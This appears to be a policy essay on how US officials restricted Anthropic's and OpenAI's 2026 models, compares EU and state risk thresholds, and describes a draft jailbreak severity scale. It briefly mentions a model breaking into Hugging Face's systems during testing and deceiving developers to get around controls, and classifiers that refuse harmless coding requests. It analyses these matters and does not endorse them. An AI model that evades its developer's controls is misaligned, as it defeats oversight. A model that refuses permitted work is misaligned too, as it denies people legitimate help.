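| Fixed wait before release | Nobody, because the law sets the date | None | None, unless the law allows exemptions |
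| Order to correct the fault | The developer, once officials accept the repair | Whether the attack still works in a new test | Review by the agency, then a court |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | A judge | Commerce's case that severe harm is imminent | A higher court |
| Amodei's November rules | The responsible agency | An unacceptable risk, or a capability without the required protection | The administrative process, then probably a court |
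| Licence | The licensing agency | The developer's case that the model is safe enough | Similar, but the model stays unreleased meanwhile |

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would spend the last ten days attacking the classifiers, because it would have to judge the model as customers would use it. If the classifiers held, the developer would have won the argument. If CAISI broke through them on day 28, the developer could still release the model on day 31, but it would have to publish the finding and explain its decision.

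If CAISI hadn't finished testing by the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, and the blueprint doesn't say whether the incomplete results would have to be published. A developer that expected a bad report would have a reason to answer the testers' questions slowly. Congress could remove that incentive by extending the deadline by the length of any delay the developer caused.

A judge applying the October draft would probably allow the release. Six successful attacks on a simulated network show what the model can do, but to prove an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the government would also have to show that someone was likely to get past the classifiers and attack a target where they could do that much harm. Under Amodei's threshold rule, the agency could block the model on the same evidence if the classifiers fell short of the required standard. His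 waiting period would stop the developer from using the model to develop its successor, but wouldn't affect the release.

An appeal would help the developer only if it were quick. After six months, competitors would probably have released something better, so the developer would gain little by winning. But if it could release the model during the appeal, the block would be pointless. A law would have to settle whether the developer must wait during the appeal, and for how long. Classified evidence makes a fair hearing harder, because the developer can't respond to evidence it hasn't seen, even if a judge can examine it in private.

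The way the developer releases the model also affects whether officials can correct a mistake. If customers reach the model only through the developer's servers, officials can order the developer to withdraw it. Anthropic's June framework would let the government reverse a deployment as well as block one. If the developer publishes the weights on day 31 and officials discover a mistake on day 40, nobody can recall them.

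## How voluntary the testing has been in practice

In June 2026, within weeks of Trump's order disclaiming a licence requirement, the US government restricted access to the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It used export-control law against Anthropic. With OpenAI it only had to ask. The White House still describes its testing as voluntary, a word that can mean at least four things here:

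- **No legal duty.** The developer breaks no law by refusing.
- **No penalty for refusing.** Officials don't respond with some other power they hold.
- **A real alternative.** The developer has another option that it could reasonably take.
- **Freedom to leave.** A developer that has started cooperating can stop.

An arrangement may impose no duty to take part and still not be fully voluntary, because refusing can have consequences. For example, an employee may have no duty to work on a Saturday but still expect to lose a promotion by staying home.

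### The halt on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others had helped the company test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, so Anthropic had already taken part in voluntary testing. The administration had also tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac.

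Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials on 11 June that his researchers had got round Fable's safeguards and obtained restricted information about cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei then had several calls with the administration. At 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it turned both models off for everyone.

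Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In public, officials talked mainly about the jailbreak. The two concerns would be connected if a foreign intelligence service could use the jailbreak to access Mythos's abilities through Fable. But Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

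The two sides disagreed about almost everything else. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if the two sides spent hours arguing about the jailbreak before officials set the 90-minute deadline.

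Anthropic later tested the technical claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable had in Amazon's report. This is the company's own evidence, but the government had the means to answer it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House hearing on 14 July that the order rested on the department's evaluation of the risks rather than "a phone call", and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may still have thought the underlying model dangerous, but a good result in the safeguard tests evidently didn't protect the company.

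Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order, because the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Dean Ball couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that it had any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

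Commerce eased the order on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He lifted it for both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable "and future models", according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

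The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and a letter from five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) gives the same figure. Press accounts vary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 19 days up to 30 June, which is right only if both the first and last days count. Fable's customers regained access on 1 July, about 19 days after the shutdown, and the approved Mythos users regained it after two weeks.

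Before the shutdown, nobody had announced a threshold that either model crossed. Afterward, an administration official told Axios that other models on the market were below Mythos's level, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release.

### Whether export law covers a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company exports sensitive goods, software or technology. Under regulations from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. An export order could therefore cover Anthropic's foreign employees.

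Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about the risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give that concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in the world.

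It is doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A customer abroad sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this authority.

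Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign company can copy a model by questioning it (distillation), so giving it access resembles transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument but finds it unconvincing. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should have that effect for a hosted model.

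Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He argues that the rules fit model weights well, but that a control on weights would mostly affect foreign employees, including some whom Anthropic might need to repair the fault. Commerce could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, if they contain information necessary for using cyberattack tools. According to the Harvard essay, however, Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. The government's legal case looks strongest for the weights and weakest for ordinary foreign customers, whose access was the reason Anthropic had to shut the models down worldwide.

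No court has decided the question, but a doubtful power can still be very effective if the government can use it before a court rules. Legion LegalTech, which had developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Anthropic did not join the case, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order.

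### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to restrict the launch. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), they asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards. The White House cited no legal power to restrict the launch, since it was making a request.

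On 26 June OpenAI released Sol, its flagship, and two cheaper versions to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), puts it more gently, saying that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Altman was blunter on X, writing that he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

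OpenAI complied but objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It also said Sol was below the critical cyber level on its own scale. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned that departing from Trump's pro-innovation strategy would be dangerous.

The restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI did more testing while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, the company announced that it would launch all three versions publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as the administration giving a green light. A White House official disagreed: "No such permission is required or granted," and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Yet a week earlier Lutnick had written that Commerce worked with Anthropic to "analyze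 and approve" Fable 5.

As with Anthropic, the government had published no threshold, and the classified benchmark wasn't due until 1 August. OpenAI had some informal warning, because the official who spoke to Axios after the Anthropic shutdown had said the government would step in when a model reached Mythos's level. But a company can't easily measure whether its model is "Mythos-like".

### Four senses applied to the two cases

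| Sense of voluntary | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No legal duty | Yes until 12 June, then no | Yes throughout |
| No penalty for refusing | No, if Sacks's account is right | Never tested |
| A real alternative | Hardly any | Some, but costly |
| Freedom to leave | No, until Commerce lifted the order | Yes on paper |

Refusing did Anthropic serious harm, even if officials meant only to protect the country and not to punish the company. Anthropic could in theory have kept serving Americans, but it had no way to identify them quickly. It could also have sued, but a final judgment would probably have taken longer than the order lasted.

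OpenAI was in a better position, because it could have kept selling its older models while it argued, or launched Sol and risked a government response. But it had just seen what the government could do to Anthropic. OpenAI said it accepted the limits because they were the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected that refusing would delay the wider launch. Fear of similar treatment can't be the whole explanation, since Axios reported that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic shut its models down.

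Kessler removed some of the doubt about penalties at a hearing in July. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. His statement and the White House official's can both be true, because a developer can have good reason to fear refusing a test even if it has no legal duty to take it.

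The hardest sense of "voluntary" to judge is whether developers are free to leave, because none is known to have withdrawn from an American test. Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future models makes leaving harder for that company. In September, it reportedly refused to submit Mythos 5.1 to British testers while still giving American testers access. It may have had other reasons, but this difference is what one would expect if refusing the Americans is riskier.

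### The government's case for speed and discretion

If officials had good reason to think that foreign spies could get dangerous cyber abilities from a public model, they could hardly spend months consulting on a rule. Anthropic had already released Fable, and each day of delay gave attackers more time to use it. The framework didn't exist yet, so officials had to use whatever power they had. Kessler told the hearing that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the interagency review that a licence application does, and that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also called the restrictions a step toward objective standards across the government.

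Discretion also has advantages. No one could have written a good rule for a capability that had appeared only weeks earlier, and a detailed public explanation of the jailbreak might have helped attackers. Commerce lifted its order in less than three weeks, once Anthropic had a fix, as Sacks had said it would.

These are good arguments for an emergency power, but they don't explain why Commerce gave Anthropic so little detail in private, or why it covered every foreigner when its stated worry was military intelligence in particular countries. Speed is a weaker argument in OpenAI's case, because the company hadn't released Sol and the government had been looking at it for a month.

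Unpredictable restrictions can also do damage. The five senators worry that customers who can't count on American models will turn to Chinese ones. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The restrictions may also put the testing at risk. CAISI and the export-control bureau are both part of the Commerce Department, so a developer that shares a worrying result with CAISI may be giving the department grounds to restrict its model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned afterward that the shutdown could discourage companies from being open with the government.

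### Whether the episodes explain the demand for criteria and deadlines

OpenAI was already asking for a legal deadline and clear criteria at the start of June, more than a week before the order against Anthropic, so the restrictions can't have created that demand. Amodei had also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" before the letter arrived. The companies had ordinary commercial reasons to want predictable launch dates.

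But the episodes made the demand much more urgent. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" on the day it began the limited preview, and Anthropic called for a "durable, transparent process" on the day Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, because there was no agreed standard for when the government should act.

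The deadline in OpenAI's blueprint could have set a fixed end for the GPT-5.6 preview. It would have helped Anthropic less, because Anthropic had already released its models. Anthropic needed reasons for the order, time to respond and someone to appeal to. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked about these points in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Their questions included whether Commerce had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily and given it a chance to fix the problem.

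In their letter of 3 August, the senators asked the administration to set out a process with notice, deadlines, standards for emergencies and a right to appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they informally request changes to a model while raising the prospect of export controls. This question matters for any future law because if Congress wrote clear criteria and deadlines for CAISI but left the export-control power alone, Commerce could still send another letter after a model passed its tests.

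## Who sets the thresholds for testing and restricting a model

When US officials restricted new models in June 2026, they had published no threshold, meaning a stated level at which a duty or restriction begins. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI would set one. Lawmakers, agencies and companies use four main kinds:

- **Training compute:** the number of arithmetic operations the developer used to train the model.
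- **Company revenue:** how much the developer earned, usually in the previous year.
- **Measured capability:** what the model can do in tests, such as breaking into a well-defended network.
- **Official designation:** a decision by an authority that a model is covered. Under the June order, the decision rests on a classified benchmark.

Anyone with access to a developer's records can check how much computation or money it used, but measuring a model's capability takes skilled testers and access to the model. The developer usually has more of both than anyone else.

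### Training compute

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether a law will cover the model.

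But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers can build more capable models without using more of it, for example by improving their training methods. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match a model that had taken 8 × 10^26. A fixed threshold would eventually miss models as capable as those it used to cover.

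Developers can also let a finished model make more attempts, which adds nothing to the cost of training. If a model breaks into a network in 2% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100). Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a long task, can have a similar effect. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists scaffolding and reach (how widely people use a model) among the reasons a model below the state of the art may still pose serious risks.

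Distillation creates a different gap, because a small model trained on a large one's outputs can gain much of the large model's ability with little compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the European Union partly closes this gap by counting the compute used for both the original model and the distillation. California, New York and Illinois count any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an earlier model. If the original run took 8 × 10^25 operations and later training took 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds those states' threshold, although neither stage does alone.

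### Company revenue

All three states reserve their fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold tests whether a company can afford to comply. It protects small companies and relies on a figure that accountants already produce.

Revenue does not measure how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would stay below the threshold, although Anthropic's proposal to count research spending as well would cover it. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that first earned more than $500 million in 2027 would not take on the fuller duties until January 2028. The states count affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

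### Measured capability and official designation

Capability thresholds come closest to measuring what people are worried about, and a huge model that turns out to be harmless doesn't trigger them. Their main weakness is that the result depends on how hard the testers try. If testers gave the model from the earlier example only ten attempts at the network, there would be an 82% chance (0.98^10) that all ten failed, and the testers might conclude that the model was below the threshold. A developer also can't run the tests until it has at least partly trained the model, which may already need protection from theft by then.

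When government officials designate which models are covered, they can use classified knowledge of attackers and their targets, and they can revise the test without waiting for a legislature. But if the test is classified, companies can't check their own models against it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order has the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and leaving the final decision with the agencies. These centres depend on government sponsors for money rather than on the developers they would assess, but Lincoln Laboratory's sponsor is the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. The assessors would probably catch technical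 mistakes, but they seem less likely to challenge the NSA's choice of threshold.

The European Commission can also designate models, but its criteria are public and set out in an annex to the law.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations, so the developer of a model above that threshold has to argue that it lacks them.

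The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class.

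Developers in this class have four further duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

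These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. None of them requires permission for a release.

The EU's lawmakers wrote in a recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that the compute threshold should change over time to reflect better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, but it was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

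The states set their compute threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and one that also meets the revenue test is a "large frontier developer". The definitions are almost identical in California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026, and the engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

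| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for fuller duties | More than $500 million in the preceding year | Same | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
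| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's amendments also addressed Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the original bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

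A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish all this on the day of release, so the public may get no warning. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

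A large developer's most important duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The states don't set those thresholds, so two companies could choose very different ones and both comply. Illinois's auditors would check whether a developer had followed its framework, not whether the framework was any good.

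The laws define a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. California and New York specify that a fall in share value isn't property damage.

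The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not meet this threshold for a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. A regulator could try to invoke the provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Lehane wrote in September that developers should have to notify an organisation promptly when their models get past its security and access its protected systems during testing, which would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

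The fines are small. California caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In Illinois the maximum is $3 million, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The same report says Illinois lawmakers amended the audit rules partly to meet concerns from Anthropic, so a developer had some influence on the law as well as on its own framework.

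### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it, according to the *Preparedness Framework*.

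OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The managers who decide whether the safeguards are good enough are therefore also responsible for the company's products and revenue.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A critique published at the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment", because it was vague about how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. The critique also faulted OpenAI for not yet having worked out what to do about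 a Critical model, and sixteen months later the company had such a model.

### Anthropic's levels and the pause it dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The third level required stronger security and safeguards for models that might substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided which level a model needed, so the decision stayed inside the company, as it did at OpenAI.

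The policy also committed Anthropic to pause training or hold a model back until the company had the protections that model needed. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace of development. The argument has some merit, and a company that pauses also loses the chance to study the newest models and influence how others handle them. But any developer in a close race can give the same reason, and developers are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close. A promise to pause only when comfortably ahead is much weaker, and Anthropic judges for itself how far ahead it is.

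Since dropping the pledge, the company has still postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but it can now choose when to slow down.

State law does little to restrain such changes. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The duty also applies only to the framework the company publishes to satisfy the law, so a company with a second document can put its firmest promises there, where regulators can't enforce them. thezvi reports that Anthropic keeps a separate framework for legal compliance. OpenAI also published a separate document in May 2026, its Frontier Governance Framework, which CIO Dive describes as a response to the California law and the EU's code of practice.

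### What each threshold meant for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it placed the model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack "many well-protected systems" without a human directing it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

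The table shows what each threshold would have required. The entries for Europe and California hold only if Astra's training compute passed the thresholds there. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, but it wrote its May framework with both sets of rules in mind, so it evidently expects them to cover its best models.

| Threshold | What it required | When | What outsiders can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
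| EU, 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission, followed by the four duties for systemic-risk models | Within two weeks of OpenAI knowing that training would pass the figure | Astra's training compute and the date of the notice |
| California, 10^26 operations and $500 million | A safety framework, summaries of internal risks, and a public report on the model | The framework before Astra existed, the summaries at intervals, the report by 3 September | Astra's training compute and the contents of the summaries |
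| New York and Illinois | Nothing yet | From 2027 and 2028 | |
| Classified benchmark under the June order | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | From about 4 August, if no partners got Astra before 3 September | The threshold, Astra's score, and how long the review lasted |
| OpenAI's High level | Safeguards before release | By 3 September | When Astra reached the level |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Safeguards during development | From 1 September at the latest | When Astra reached the level |

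The European rule would have applied to Astra first, possibly before training began, because OpenAI could have calculated the compute from its plans. Both the European and Californian rules would have treated Astra the same as a much weaker model trained with the same amount of compute. Only OpenAI's own threshold is known to have distinguished Astra from such a model. The classified benchmark may also have distinguished it, since Altman confirmed that the government reviewed Astra, but nobody has said whether the NSA's director designated Astra a covered model.

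The Critical level requires protection during development, but OpenAI took 26 days to go from suspecting that Astra had reached it to saying that it had. On a strict reading, the extra duties began only at the end of that period. OpenAI seems to have taken the suspicion seriously before then. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the outlet in August that it was slowing the release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the early evidence had added urgency to work on monitoring and containment throughout training. Even so, Astra may have gained the ability some time before anyone tested for it, and protections added later can't cover that time.

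The definition also left OpenAI to decide how many systems count as "many", how well protected they had to be, and which tools to give the model. If it had rated Astra only High, it would have needed safeguards by release but not during development. California could have objected if OpenAI's public statements about the risk were misleading, but the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a regulator would have a hard time proving the company wrong in a borderline case.

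In response to the Critical rating, OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios reports that these protections may also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated Critical can still be released if OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient.

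### Developers' knowledge and governments' authority

Astra is a good example of why developers need some part in setting thresholds. OpenAI could test the model while it was still in development and announce its concern within a day. No legislature could have defined a new cyber capability in that time. A company that wants to correct a badly placed threshold can also do so in weeks.

A developer may not want to set a strict threshold, because a lenient one lets it launch sooner and spend less on safeguards, while other people bear much of the harm if the threshold turns out to be wrong. Companies don't always choose the convenient answer. OpenAI gave its own model, Astra, the highest rating, despite some drawbacks for itself and its customers. But the rating was also good publicity for Astra's capabilities, and it delayed the release by weeks at most. Having to keep a finished model off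 the market for a year would be a stronger test of the framework.

OpenAI's Lehane wrote in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks, and called for mandatory rules based on capability. In July he had argued that democratic governments should make the critical decisions, "not solely" the laboratories. He also wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, which would leave little room for a state to set its own capability thresholds.

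Voters can remove a government that sets a bad threshold, at least if the threshold is public. Governments also know things about foreign hackers that companies don't. Governments' record so far is mixed. The states' compute threshold is crude, the NSA's benchmark is secret, and the European Commission hasn't used its power to update the European threshold.

California has at least planned for its definitions to go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are sensible, and the classified benchmark does badly on all three. But compute and revenue meet them more easily than capability does, because capability is harder to predict and check, so a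 threshold that scores well could still miss a small, cheap model that is dangerous.

One way to combine the approaches is to use compute to decide which developers must run tests, and a published capability threshold to decide what protection a model needs. Europe already uses something close to this to decide which models are covered. If an agency set the capability threshold, as Amodei proposed in November, it would need the companies' help writing the threshold and access to test results during development. In early August, when OpenAI began to suspect that Astra was critical, California required only one regular report on internal risks, a summary about every three months.

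## Industry-led standards and the record of voluntary commitments

Developers have offered to write some of the missing rules themselves. An industry-led standard is a rule or measure that developers write, alone or jointly, and that has no legal force. It only helps if companies follow it even when doing so costs them money. Developers have made enough promises since 2023 to give some idea of how often they follow through in such cases.

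### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Quartz (2026) reported that after the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. An earlier scheme, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), covered only the company's own products.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that Anthropic took the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as its model. Security teams have used CVSS since 2005 to rate flaws in ordinary software. An analyst answers fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attacker needs a password, and how much data the attacker could read or change. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher is critical.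 The shared scale helps organizations that have never spoken, such as a software supplier and a hospital, agree on which flaw to repair first.

Jailbreaks also vary in severity. Fable's classifiers block some harmless requests by design, which makes them more likely to catch dangerous ones. Someone who bypasses them may therefore obtain ransomware or only a routine scan for known flaws, so a count of jailbreaks is not very informative.

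The draft scale, which Anthropic calls Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes and add up the results.

| Axis | What it measures | How the scoring works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Highest if it produces expert-level work with severe consequences. A zero ends the scoring at CJS-0 |
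| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Higher when the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Highest if it is already public, zero if it takes months of specialist work to find |

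Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were three, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it. This stops a company from lowering a bad result after the calculation, though it can still dispute the four scores that go into it.

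Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that lets a model find it today scores zero, because every scanner already detects it. Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10, because CVSS rates the flaw itself, whereas Anthropic's scale rates what an attacker gains from a particular model.

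That is a sensible thing to measure when deciding whether to withdraw a model. But if one developer releases a poorly protected model that is very good at hacking, jailbreaks of every other company's models become less severe on the scale, even though attackers are better equipped. The scale also fits Anthropic's defence in June that less capable models could find the same flaws Fable had found. If officials had accepted that claim, the jailbreak that led to the shutdown might have scored zero.

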